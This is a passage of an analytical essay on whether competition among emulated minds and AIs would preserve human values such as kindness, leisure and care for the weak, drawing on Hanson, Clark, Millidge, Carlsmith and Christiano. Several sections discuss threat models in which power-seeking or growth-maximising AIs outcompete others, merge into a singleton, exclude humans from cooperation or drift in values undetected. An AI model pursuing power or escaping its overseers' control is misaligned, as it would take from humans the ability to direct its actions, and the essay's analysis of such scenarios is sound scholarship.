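Hanson says his two types match the difference between rich and poor countries in the World Values Survey. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel 2010) draws on almost 400 surveys by this and similar projects, and places each country on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, obedience and national pride, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put order and economic security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance, trust and political participation. Poor countries score toward the traditional and survival ends. The share of people who say God is very important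 in their lives ranges from 98 per cent in some traditional countries to 3 per cent in some secular ones.

Across 86 societies, the average self-expression score correlates at 0.81 with income per person, so income statistically accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. Among the 29 richest societies, the correlation is 0.43 and income accounts for less than a fifth of the variation, partly because these countries' incomes differ less. Because no country in the surveys lives by foraging, the surveys can support Hanson's claim that rich people have moved away from farmers' values, but not his claim that they have returned to foragers' values.

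Some critics doubt that the answers are comparable across countries. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) reports that a closely related index has a scale that differs between countries and cultural zones, and that it mixes several kinds of value. *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) argues that researchers should judge such an index mainly by how well it correlates with outside facts, and *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research* (2024) also questions whether values should be declared incomparable because an index fails tests of measurement equivalence. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to predict which countries will become democratic, but it helps less in finding out which values poverty changes, because a score that combines several values can correlate closely with income even if only some of those values do.

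Some of the change is reversible. Inglehart and Welzel say that economic collapse reversed it in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain during the Great Depression, and in most former Soviet states in the 1990s. Those reversals happened within a few years, far too fast for selection among people to have caused them.

Nationality predicts people's values much better than income, education or sex does, so people do not simply adjust their values to their own pay. University-educated Americans hold values closer to those of less educated Americans than to those of educated Europeans. Inglehart and Welzel's explanation is that people who grow up taking survival for granted give priority to other goals, so a country's values shift as younger generations replace older ones. A country's religious history also continues to influence its values after it becomes wealthy.

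If childhood matters that much, Hanson's comparison between ems and farmers has a gap. Farmers' children grew up poor, but an em copied from an adult in a rich country would already have had a secure childhood, and so would all its copies. It might keep the values of the rich through decades of poverty, unless employers removed those values through selection or retraining.

### Whether diligence spread by selection

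The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that selection did change farmers, at least in England. He and Gillian Hamilton had studied more than two thousand wills, mostly from 1585 to 1638, and found that the richest men left roughly four surviving children and the poorest roughly two. The economy barely grew, so there were not enough good positions for all the children of the rich, and many moved down into humbler trades. Clark thinks they brought their parents' diligence, thrift and patience with them, through upbringing and perhaps genes, until these traits were common throughout society. As evidence, he cites falling interest rates, which suggest people became more willing to wait, as well as falling violence and rising literacy.

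The wills are good evidence that richer people had larger families, but much weaker evidence about character, because Clark had no measure of anyone's diligence. A rich man's son might have been rich only because he inherited land. Interest rates also fell elsewhere in Europe, and more secure property could explain the fall without any change in people's patience. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey objected that children regress towards the average, so the advantage of a thrifty ancestor would fade within a few generations.

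A rough calculation shows what McCloskey's objection depends on. Suppose the poorest men in the wills were 1.5 standard deviations below average wealth and left two children, and the richest were 1.5 above and left four. A man one standard deviation richer than average then left about 22 per cent more children than average. If diligence correlates with wealth at 0.2 and affects family size only through wealth, parents weighted by their number of children are 0.044 standard deviations more diligent than adults in general (0.2 × 0.22). If children keep on average 40 per cent of this difference, diligence rises by about 0.018 standard deviations per generation.

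Over 20 generations, or about 600 years, this adds up to 0.35 standard deviations, enough to make the average person as diligent as someone at about the 64th percentile of the original population. That assumes the average towards which children regress rises with the population, as it does for genes. If children instead take the other 60 per cent from a fixed outside standard, such as an unchanging church teaching, the gain stops at about 0.03 standard deviations. McCloskey is right in the second case and Clark could be right in the first, but even then the change is modest. Clark and Neil Cummins later found that rich English couples who married after about 1780 no longer had larger families than poorer couples, so this pressure ended as the country industrialised.

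An em copy keeps all of its original's diligence. With the same weak preference for diligent workers, 20 rounds of copying would raise average diligence by about 0.9 standard deviations. At one round a week, as in the earlier example of firms choosing new templates, that would take five months.

### What lasted and what hardened

Poor farmers still married, sang, danced and told jokes. Family ties and religion are, if anything, stronger in poor societies than in rich ones. Charity survived too. Islamic law made almsgiving a duty, and from 1601 English law required parishes to tax their residents to support the poor. Across all camps combined, Agta adults spent about a third of the day at leisure, and had company for 72 per cent of it. About half the adults they spent time with were not related to them by blood or marriage.

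Much of this was useful. Families provided labour and care in old age, religion encouraged people to keep their promises, and parish relief kept labourers alive until the next harvest. So Hanson could count it as support for his view that competition preserves human habits because they work. Feast days are harder to explain that way. In 1536 Henry VIII's government abolished most of the holy days that fell during the harvest, complaining that they took too much time from work. Villagers had kept them for centuries despite the lost work, because no village without feasts had grown fast enough to replace the villages that had them.

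Commercial work may have threatened festivals more than poverty did. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, whose figures Bhui and colleagues cite, estimates that men in London worked about 2,300 hours a year before the Industrial Revolution and 3,300 by its end, or about 19 more hours a week. He attributes much of the increase to Londoners giving up holy days and the custom of taking Mondays off. They still enjoyed holidays, as their descendants did when hours fell again, but for several generations they had far fewer.

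Other parts of farming life became harsher. Many agrarian societies held slaves or serfs, gave husbands and fathers wide powers to beat their families, and treated executions and animal fights as entertainment. Parliament did not begin to end slavery in most of the British Empire until 1833 and did not ban bear-baiting until 1835, when Britain was one of the richest countries in the world. Similarly, in the modern surveys, self-expression scores correlate at 0.75 with an index of how well governments respect human rights.

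Poverty alone does not explain the cruelty. Slave buyers were mostly well off, and some of the worst slavery served rich plantation owners. Some foragers were also neither gentle nor equal. The Kwakiutl, who lived by fishing and gathering, had hereditary chiefs and slaves as well as the potlatch ceremonies Bostrom mentions. They also had plentiful salmon, which they could dry, store and fight over. Coercion seems to need something the powerful can seize and control, and harsh customs then teach everyone to accept the coercion. An em's file would be easier to seize than a field or a store of salmon, so this history is more worrying for ems than the history of leisure.

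### Why farmers had more slack than ems would

Selection could act only slowly on farmers because their children took decades to grow up and inherited a mixture of two people's traits. Wealth could therefore reverse much of farming's effect on human values. People in rich countries now work less than their great-grandparents, have fewer children and care less about obedience, even though they descend from farmers. If selection had removed the taste for leisure, higher pay would not have brought it back.

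Farmers living at subsistence also earned more than they needed to keep themselves alive. In a farming population, subsistence income is the income that keeps the population steady, so it has to pay for raising children. If two parents support themselves and three children, each adult produces enough for two and a half people. A young man could therefore spend money on a fiddle and marry a year later. An em's subsistence wage includes no such surplus.

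The farming year also included periods of rest. *Oil palm and gendered time use* compares two places in West Kalimantan, Indonesia. In one, people cleared and planted temporary plots in the forest, and rest almost always followed periods of intense labour. In the other, people worked on oil-palm plantations, where the pressure to work was persistent and women used their official breaks to go home and cook. An em's employer would have no off-season unless demand fell, and could then stop paying for the hardware.

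Population growth used up farmers' gains slowly. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of the English in the fourteenth century, labourers' real wages roughly doubled and stayed high for more than a hundred years. Ems that copied themselves freely could use up a much larger gain within months.

Ems would have a few advantages over farmers. Hanson thinks fear made farmers obedient, and some of that fear came from hunger and disease, but ems would not go hungry or catch plague. They would also start with moral ideas that most farmers never met, including the idea that slavery is wrong. Because of these differences, farmers' cruelty doesn't directly predict how ems would treat one another.

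Hanson called the preference for leisure over work a forager value in a reply to Alexander on Overcoming Bias. If he is right, that preference has survived about four hundred generations since farming began, which is good evidence that human motives can persist through scarcity when selection is slow.

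## Millidge's argument that competition produced human kindness

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that harsh competition created affection, play and moral rules, so more competition need not destroy them. This goes further than pointing out that friendship and feast days survived thousands of years of farming, since they may have survived only because selection among farmers was slow. Millidge's talk, given in San Diego in December 2025, was about a world of many rival AIs, but the argument suits ems at least as well, because they would start out with human kindness and would only have to keep it.

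Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes how competition can strip away everything that does not help a competitor win. On that view, minds that copy themselves freely end up as identical maximisers of resources and reproduction. Millidge replies that our ancestors also competed severely for scarce resources, and that this competition produced us. He argues that a theory must have something wrong with it if it implies that such competition leaves nothing of value.

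### How rivalry could produce affection

People who band together usually beat people who fight one another. Millidge thinks most of our sociable motives evolved to hold such bands together. Friends help each other through bad times. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone growing too strong for the rest to restrain. Play and curiosity instead push a learner to try new things. Culture then turns these drives into rules that parents can teach, such as duty, charity and justice. Many other mammals show affection and play, so he doubts that these are accidents of human history.

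Research on human origins supports part of this. Econlib's *The Cooperative Ape* quotes Nichola Raihani's book *The Social Instinct*, which contrasts chimpanzees, who live mostly on fruit and leaves, with early humans, who had to dig up buried tubers or hunt. Those skills are hard to learn just by watching, so people who could not rely on others to teach them would have gone hungry. In *Earth a Status Report*, Hanson notes that competition has governed life for four billion years, and animals with brains for at least half a billion, and he thinks most of those animals' lives were worth living.

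Bostrom asked what grounds we have for thinking that friendship and play will stay useful. Millidge's argument gives us some, because ems would still have to find allies, catch cheats and explore, as humans did in the Pleistocene. But his history shows only that competition can produce kindness. Competition also produced parasitic worms, and flour beetles that eat one another. Only a species that values kindness would ask where kindness came from, so our own kindness is weak evidence of how often competition produces it.

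Millidge is less convincing about *slack*, the room to do things that do not help a creature compete. Alexander and others think slack protects human values. Millidge thinks it mostly produces random drift, and that most random changes lead to things nobody would value. Recent history is evidence against this, since people in rich countries have used their slack to work less and to outlaw many cruelties that farming societies accepted.

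### Why no single competitor takes over

Plankton species compete for the same sunlight in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single best species has replaced all the others. Millidge gives several reasons. Investing more in any one ability brings diminishing returns. An organism has limited energy, so it cannot be best at everything. Each new species also creates openings for others, such as those that eat it.

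His main reason is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which the success of a type depends on how common it is. Suppose most of the trial lawyers in an em city are copies of one brilliant woman. Every opponent has a reason to study her habits, and a lawyer trained to exploit them can beat thousands of her copies with the same trick. Her copies lose business to lawyers who argue differently, until one of those lawyers has been copied enough to be worth studying too.

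This kind of variety can be unpleasant. Imagine that ems often dispute pieces of hardware worth 4. Sharers split the hardware with other sharers and give way to fighters. When two fighters meet, one wins 4 and the other loses 10 in legal costs, so they average −3. Fighters multiply when they are rare, because a lone fighter among sharers gets 4 from each dispute while the sharers get 2. If sharers are rare, they multiply instead, because a lone sharer among fighters gets 0, which is better than −3. The population settles at 40 per cent fighters, and everybody averages 1.2, compared with 2 if there were no fighters.

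Selection therefore preserves bullies as well as peaceful individuals. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) draws a similar lesson from the biologist John Maynard Smith: everyone may gain in the long run if all are generous, but agents reliably evolve to exploit generosity.

### The conditions, applied to ems

Millidge expects cooperative values to evolve only under certain conditions: roughly equal power, gains from trade, cheating that is possible but punishable, memory and reputation, communication, and limited computing power. An em economy would meet some of these conditions better than human societies do, and others much worse.

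Copies of one file are equal in ability, but lineages could differ enormously in size. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) points out that an agent stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all its rivals combined, and compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which weaker players ally against the leader. For example, if one lineage owns 30 per cent of the hardware and seven others own 10 per cent each, the largest can beat any one rival but not all seven together. Once the largest lineage owns well over half, it has much less to fear from an alliance. The difference in power is even greater between an em and whoever controls its file, since an em whose owner can pause or delete it at any moment cannot join a coalition or take revenge.

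Ems can trade more easily than the AIs Millidge worries about. Each of those AIs wants a single thing, such as paperclips or staplers, so they have little to offer each other. Ems are human, and people want many things at different times and can usually find something to exchange. At subsistence wages, however, all ems urgently want hardware, and in the short run one lineage can get more only if another gets less.

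Honesty is useful only where people could cheat and others could make them regret it. Ems might be unable to cheat, because inspectors could test a saved mind repeatedly or read it directly. Millidge suggests that if monitoring made cheating impossible, many human values would lose their purpose and disappear, "although maybe this is good".

Ems can talk, and copies that share a past need to explain little to one another. But differences in speed would make conversation harder. For an em running a thousand times faster than a human, a one-minute chat with someone at human speed lasts nearly 17 hours. Fast and slow ems might exchange letters, but they would find it hard to become friends.

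The condition about computing power is less obvious. Millidge regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts that save people from working out each time whether a theft would be safe. Suppose a search for an untraceable theft costs $10 in computing, and one search in twenty finds a theft worth $100. The average search then gains $5, which is less than it costs, so following the rule is better. If computing becomes cheap enough for a search to cost $2, an em with no other objection to stealing would do better to drop the rule and keep searching. Ems would think like humans at first and need human shortcuts, but their whole economy depends on cheap computing.

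### A copy that lives for an hour

The *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard model of cooperation, explains why memory and reputation matter. Two ems agree to swap work, and each can deliver or cheat. If both deliver, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If they meet only once, each em gains more by cheating whatever the other does, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other delivers and 1 rather than 0 if the other cheats.

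Now suppose that after each swap there is a chance *p* of another one, and that a single act of cheating ends cooperation for good. An em that always delivers expects

3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*)

An em that cheats in the first round gains 5 in that round and 1 in every later one, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) in total. Delivering is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, so *p* must be at least one half. Honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14 if *p* is 0.9, but 3.75 and 5.25 if *p* is 0.2. Millidge prefers a more forgiving strategy, which punishes a cheat but resumes cooperation if the other side does, but that strategy too can deter cheating only if there are later rounds in which to punish it.

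A copy that exists for one deal has no such future. Its *p* is zero, so it cheats if it cares only about its own gains. Fitting six ten-minute deals into the hour does not help if both sides know which deal is the last. They will cheat in the sixth, so they have nothing to protect in the fifth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier deal. This matters because Hanson expects most ems to be temporary copies.

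The lineage, however, will still be trading next year. Suppose that customers refuse to cooperate with any copy called John once they learn that one John has cheated, and that they learn of each case with probability *q*. Cheating gains the lineage 2 today and puts at risk 2 in every later round, so honesty pays when

*q* ≥ (1 − *p*)/*p*

If the lineage has a 99 per cent chance of another deal after each one, customers need to discover only about 1 per cent of the cheating to deter it. The lineage's reputation can therefore keep copies honest even when each copy's life is too short for its own reputation to do so.

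This works only if the copy cares at least a little about what happens to the other Johns. If customers discover half of all cheating, a copy that could keep the proceeds for itself would still stay honest as long as it gave the lineage's losses about 2 per cent of the weight it gives its own gains. Shulman's superorganisms would easily care that much, and so would most people who felt any loyalty to their family. Customers must also have other surgeons to go to, because they can't shun John if he is the only one in the city.

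Today's AI agents raise a similar problem. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that agents can copy, split and merge, so a court may struggle to identify which one caused harm. They propose a lasting legal entity, the *A-corp*, that owns the computing power and other resources its AIs need. The AIs controlling an A-corp would have reason to share it only with AIs that have the same goals, and Arbel and colleagues expect such entities to respond rationally to the threat of liability. An em lineage with a bank account and a reputation to protect would have similar incentives.

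People often cooperate even when cheating would earn them more. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) observe that humans are prone to cooperate even with strangers, and that many do so in anonymous prisoner's dilemmas played only once. Ems would inherit this habit, which would help at first. But if 90 per cent of ems always delivered and the rest always cheated, and they met at random with no way to trace a cheat, honest ems would earn an average of 2.7 per deal and cheats 4.6. If employers then copied each type in proportion to its earnings, honest ems would fall below half of the population after four rounds of copying.

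A LessWrong commenter on the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognisable Values* argues that people can be exploited because they cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them. The commenter fears that this cooperation will collapse once flexible, selfish minds that copy themselves quickly start competing with them.

### Cooperation among the strong

Reciprocity protects those who have something to give back. Hendrycks notes that people often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, because ravens have little to offer us. AIs far more capable than humans might likewise cooperate among themselves and leave us out. Kinship is no more reliable. Hendrycks points out that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Competition between groups can make matters worse for outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help their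 own troop but attack other troops without mercy.

In an em economy, the outsiders would include biological humans, slow retirees and members of failed lineages. Ems would at least start with affection for some of them, which an AI of another design might lack. A young em might remember its human mother and want to look after her. But Millidge argues that competition preserves kindness towards useful partners, and she would no longer be useful. A lineage that looked after people like her would have to recover the cost somehow, perhaps by earning a reputation for decency.

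Millidge accepts much of this. In what is evidently his reply in the discussion, he writes that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but does not always do so. He adds that cooperation may be a common outcome of competition but "doesn't have to involve humans". This is a large concession, since care for the weak is part of what makes an economy humane.

### Helping because it pays

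One critic in the LessWrong discussion distinguishes caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from being friendly for some other benefit. The second kind can become an unthinking habit, but people drop such habits easily. The critic used to ask their parents for lifts out of habit, for example, but stopped after growing older. In the critic's view, neither someone who is kind only from habit nor someone who calculates every time is a real friend, though the first may take a little longer to betray an ally.

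Ems would start with real affection for their friends, copied from the original brain, and would not lose it merely by noticing that a friendship no longer benefited them. But employers could still copy a colder mind instead. The same critic recalls a dispute about the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that an AI rewarded for finding ways to compress its sensory data would take up science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that the AI could get far more reward by encrypting endless streams of zeros and then revealing the key. Science would get it more reward than doing nothing, but less than encrypting zeros. Similarly, friendship may be more effective than isolation at getting colleagues to cooperate, but less effective than an audited contract.

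Mind reading could favour ems that feel real friendship, although Millidge suggests that perfect monitoring would make such values unnecessary. A partner who can inspect an em will see whether it is loyal or merely calculating, and a calculating em will leave as soon as it gets a better offer. When contracts cannot cover every case, an em that really cares is the safer partner and might earn more. That advantage would shrink or disappear if engineers could build a mind that reliably keeps its promises without caring about anyone, since such a mind would be as safe a partner and perhaps cheaper to run.

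Millidge grants that very clever AIs might never need values in the moral philosopher's sense. They would keep calculating the best moment to cheat, and might conclude that it never comes. Such a society could be peaceful and rich. Another commenter compares it to a world of corporations, which also have reputations and make agreements, and says that a world containing only corporations "would be a dead one".

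### Copies instead of partners

People cooperate in good part because nobody can be in two places at once. A pharaoh who wanted to rule a distant province had to send a general, who might seize the throne, and officials, who might keep the taxes. Millidge uses this example to explain why no ancient empire conquered the world. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. The AI would then have much less need to win over strangers, and so less use for the courtesy, fairness and tolerance that people have developed for dealing with strangers.

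One of the critics calls the result "zombie dynamics", because an AI that gains more chips makes more copies of itself, which then gain more chips. A lineage of ems could do much the same. If it earns 3 from a joint project after paying strangers their share, but could earn 5 by training its own copies to do their part, it will stop hiring the strangers, however pleasant they are. But copies in different trades grow apart, as Hanson said of superorganisms, so an outside specialist may still be better than a retrained copy. As long as that is true, lineages have a reason to deal fairly with one another.

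Millidge notes that two AIs could also merge, combining their goals instead of trading, and that the assumption of separate agents in economics and game theory would then fail. He thinks the merged minds might eventually form a singleton, though perhaps one with decent values, because it would have to offer something to every mind that joined. One reader objects that each mind's say would depend on its bargaining strength, so a mind with 1 per cent of the strength would get 1 per cent of the say and a mind with none would get none. Ems could probably copy themselves long before they could merge, since merging means joining parts of different brains that nobody designed to fit together.

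Millidge says he has no good answers for a world of many AIs. He tentatively suggests making as many of them as possible share values that are good for humans, because a well-meaning majority would have strong reasons to unite against the rest. He notes that human societies contain plenty of criminals and sociopaths but usually keep them from taking over. For ems, this would mean choosing decent founders and making sure their descendants remained numerous and well armed enough to enforce the rules. Millidge adds that numbers may not be enough if attack is much easier than defence, because a single hostile mind could then do immense damage.

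## Carlsmith on whether good values can compete

Millidge's well-meaning majority will stay a majority only if it keeps pace with its rivals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether it could in *Can Goodness Compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. He uses "goodness" to mean much the same things that a humane economy leaves room for, such as conscious experience, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He assumes that these will last only if agents who care about them hold a decent share of power. Most of the talk concerns artificial intelligence and the settlement of space, but its distinctions apply to ems with little change.

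### Who works, for whom, and for what

Carlsmith thinks biological humans will be unable to compete with advanced AI as workers, but human values could still compete, because AIs could do the work while human values direct it. Similarly, when parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Most jobs combine these roles, because most people work for their own benefit. But a person might send out a highly efficient AI to earn money, then spend the proceeds on slow, inefficient human pleasures without holding the AI back. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts many of its details, but uses it to ask whether good values would still be at a disadvantage.

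An em cannot separate the roles as easily, because the same mind does the work, decides what the work is for and hopes to enjoy the results. It earns nothing while it plays cards. A lineage could divide the roles among its members, with some copies working and others living on the proceeds. But the workers would have to keep supporting the others for as long as the arrangement lasted, even though they would want an evening off just as much.

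Carlsmith also distinguishes the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue good aims from the competitive disadvantage of having those aims. The difficulty may be great because goodness is harder to measure than, say, clicks on a web page. The disadvantage would remain even if engineers could give an AI any aims they liked, since an agent that wanted only good things might still lose to one that wanted something else. Ems largely avoid the difficulty because they start with human values, so an em economy is a good test of the disadvantage.

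### Races that nobody wants

Some competition leaves everyone worse off than they need to be. Two countries may both prefer small arsenals, but each builds a large one because the other does. Both would welcome an agreement they could trust. Carlsmith is optimistic that coordination can solve many such problems, partly because better technology may make promises more credible. Ems could face a similar race over working hours. If every lineage would rather work ten hours a day than twelve, but none can cut its hours alone without falling behind, a legal limit would suit them all.

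Carlsmith's grandest example comes from Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which models settlers spreading from star to star. A small ship, or "seed", lands at a star, builds a colony from the resources there and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it. The average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

*G* = *R*/(*CA*)

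where *R* is what the colony can spend on seeds, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. If settlers at the frontier could keep *G* above 1, some of them could launch sooner or fly further, accept a lower *G* and pull ahead. The frontier therefore speeds up until *G* falls to 1. A colony might launch a trillion seeds, and on average only one would survive to found another colony.

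If all the settlers wanted to use the stars for something, they would gain by agreeing to slow down. But Hanson assumes that settlers' values vary or change enough for selection to favour the fastest. Similarly, in *The Great Filter*, he suggests that faster settlers would come to outnumber those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to multiply. After enough generations, the settlers at the frontier might care only about speed. They would then gain nothing from a treaty, and anyone who still wanted to slow down would be in conflict with them.

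Coordination therefore has to come early. Hanson (2008) writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era". In reply to his 1998 model, *Space races* argues that ships able to fly very long distances would settle the universe in few generations, so selection would have less opportunity to act. Ems would have less time to coordinate, because firms could choose new templates every week.

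### Copying a rival's strategy

Carlsmith thinks a harder problem arises if good values are a handicap in themselves. The *strategy-stealing assumption* is the claim that they are not. It is named after a proof that the second player cannot have a guaranteed win in a game where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

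The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applies the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He supposes that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to shape the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources and power they can later use for whatever they want. Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian competing with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both would gather resources and defend themselves in the same way, and they would differ only at the end, when the utilitarian made happy minds and the AI made paperclips.

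Christiano gave a reason to expect something like this in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Anyone who cares about the distant future, for selfish or generous reasons, has a motive to survive and gather resources now. "What natural selection selects for is patience," he writes. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually own more of the wealth, and people who care about government in a hundred years will work on that rather than on winning this year's votes. If selection is efficient, patient people will end up with most of the influence. Christiano expects them to use it fairly well, because people tend to be more generous when thinking about the distant future than about next week.

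He gives two reasons why history looks so different. Animals, including humans, rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so they have evolved short-term desires that happen to make them multiply. People also cannot pass on their values reliably. Children form their own, and a charity that outlives its founder has to hire staff from the general population, whose ordinary values gradually replace the founder's.

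Copying would largely solve the second problem, because a saved em keeps its original's values. It would not help with the first, because ems would have human brains and would find it as hard as people do to delay a pleasure for a century. Employers and lineages could select unusually patient people, but nobody knows how else those people would be unusual.

A reader of Christiano's 2013 essay objected that it also assumes humans will build minds with stable values before much more selection takes place, and that such minds will be efficient enough to survive. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle this well at more than 50 per cent but less than 90.

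### What it costs to spend a tenth

Suppose two em lineages each start with one unit of capital, which earns 5 per cent per period. The first reinvests everything. The second spends a tenth of its return on music and evenings with friends, so its capital grows by 4.5 per cent. After 200 periods, the ratio of their wealth is

1.05²⁰⁰ / 1.045²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,293 / 6,657 ≈ 2.6

The second lineage's share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to 28 per cent. After 1,000 periods, the first is about 118 times richer than the second, which has less than 1 per cent of the total. In *On Evolved Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that people may prefer to live by the values they have now, but says they must accept that behaviour like theirs will make up less and less of the future.

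As with Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, a falling share of the wealth is not a loss in itself, and the music lovers are still thousands of times richer than they were. But if both lineages bid for the same limited supply of hardware, the music lovers can buy a smaller share of it as their share of the wealth falls.

Now suppose the music lovers put off their spending. After 200 periods of reinvesting everything, they have 17,293 units, the same as their rival. They can then spend about 10,600 units on music and still have as much left as if they had spent a tenth all along. Spending as they went would have bought only about 740 units of music in total. By waiting, they get about 14 times as much music and do not fall behind in the meantime.

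But the rival may still be reinvesting everything after 200 periods, in which case the music lovers would start to fall behind as soon as they began to spend. Postponing their spending keeps them competitive only if they can wait until the race ends. Competition for customers in an em city has no such end, but the race to settle space may have one, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Once settlers have claimed the last reachable galaxy, extra speed is useless. A ship already carrying a vast store of navigation and engineering data could also carry instructions for what to do afterwards, which would add almost nothing to its load.

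The music lovers must also still love music when the time comes. Assadi points out that competition can change what people value, so that if they later get to choose their future, they choose it with altered values. For 200 periods, a lineage saving up for music would behave exactly like one that had forgotten about it.

### Pleasures that do not keep

People can save up for a house or a long journey, but much of what they enjoy is part of daily life and hard to postpone. Friends who have not spoken for forty years cannot simply carry on where they left off, and a parent cannot postpone a child's childhood. Someone who has only worked for decades may also have lost the ability to enjoy much else. The paperclip-making AI has none of these difficulties, since a paperclip made in a million years is just as good as one made now.

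Ems could avoid some of this by saving copies of themselves. Two friends could store copies after a good evening, with instructions to run them once the race was over, and the friendship would resume as if no time had passed. But the working copies would have to pay for this, after long experience that the stored pair had not shared. The working copies are also people, so an economy that saved all its friendship and play for the end would be inhumane for everyone who lived before then.

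Ems at subsistence could not use the strategy. An em whose pay only just covers its hardware has nothing to reinvest, and if it gives up its evening at cards, the extra pay goes on rent. It has copied its rival's strategy just to survive, and has nothing left to spend on cards later. Assadi similarly notes that many people today can spend a surplus on what they value, but that people struggling to survive may have less of it. The postponement argument therefore applies only to lineages with capital and ems whose pay stays well above the cost of hardware, which leaves out most of the ems in Hanson's forecast.

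### When copying the strategy fails

Even rich and patient agents might be unable to copy some strategies. Carlsmith worries most about rivals that value growth for its own sake, which he calls "locusts". Locusts might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Neither the utilitarian nor the paperclip maker would want to do this, because each has a use for the galaxy. They could agree with each other not to burn galaxies, but they could not reach that agreement with agents that like burning them.

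Carlsmith admits that he has chosen a rival designed to win, and that real competition might never produce one. Its success would also depend on military technology. One commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that defence in space is easier than attack. If so, those who arrived first could keep what they had claimed. The commenter estimates that leaving such rivals unrestrained would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith often hears people say confidently that defence will have the advantage, but he does not share their confidence.

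No human wants growth and nothing else, so the first ems would not be locusts. But some people come close, and ordinary ambition could move others in that direction. A woman who builds up her lineage to protect her family may come to want a larger lineage for its own sake. If that desire makes her lineage grow faster, selection will favour it. Carlsmith expects this pressure wherever something useful for gaining power can become a goal in itself.

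Moral limits are a more familiar handicap. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal gives up whatever it could have gained that way. The most competitive strategy might also depend on suffering, exploitation or tyranny. To repeat Shulman's experiments on thousands of altered minds, a decent lineage would have to create many damaged copies of its own, which is what it objected to. It could promise to compensate by making many happy minds later, but until then it would treat its copies just as its cruellest rival did. Liberal societies have so far competed well without such methods, but Carlsmith warns that about a hundred years of success covers only a small sample of the possible political systems.

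People who protect the weak have to spend resources on them, and an enemy can threaten those they protect. How much the spending matters depends on whether it grows. Suppose two lineages each have 100 units of capital earning 5 per cent per period, and one of them spends 1 unit per period on its elderly human relatives. This is equivalent to setting aside 20 units, which at 5 per cent yield 1 unit per period for ever. In the long run, that lineage's wealth settles at 80 per cent of its rival's. But if the number of dependants grows with the economy and their care always takes 1 per cent of the lineage's capital, its growth falls to 4 per cent, and after 200 periods its rival is nearly seven times as rich.

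An em earning subsistence wages could not afford even the fixed cost of looking after the biological humans alive at the start. For a lineage with capital, though, this would cost much less than looking after every copy that retires in a growing em economy. Both kinds of care have to be provided while the race is still under way.

In his 2019 essay, Christiano suggested that AIs that cared more than people do about the distant future might gain a one-time advantage, but that this would not change the basic argument. Wei Dai replied in the comments that people could still lose much of the universe's potential value through such a one-time advantage. He also doubted that people would understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano shared some of these worries, and was particularly concerned that people might hand their resources to a badly designed AI that seemed like a good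 idea at the time.

Guarding against value drift is another burden, and rivals that do not care what their successors value can avoid it. Saved states make it easier to inspect ems, but a new module or a redesign could still change an em's values in ways that are hard to detect. Suppose that upgrades double a lineage's output every year. If a careful lineage tests each upgrade for a month, it stays a month behind a careless rival, with about 6 per cent less output. If it also rejects a tenth of the possible improvement as too dangerous, it doubles only nine times in ten years and falls behind by a further factor of two every decade. In the long run, rejecting improvements would therefore do more harm than taking time to check them.

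Reflection can be a disadvantage for the same reason. Some agents might adopt a method that causes suffering because they never thought about it, even though they would have been horrified if they had.

### How bad a world of power-seekers would be

Carlsmith is unsure how bad it would be if agents that cared only about power took over. The usual fear is that competition would remove consciousness and joy and leave a single, highly efficient kind of replicator. But to gain as much power as possible, these agents would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and become more and more intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thinking is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness.

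Carlsmith is less hopeful about other good things. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, but this argument seems weaker to him than the one about consciousness. Some people think that beauty follows from good design, as in a gazelle, but missiles are also well designed, and Carlsmith does not find them very beautiful. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, as Millidge argues, though that would not make the strong treat the weak kindly. A competitive world would still have wars, but it might at least be more varied than a universe full of paperclips, because competitors would have to keep adapting to one another.

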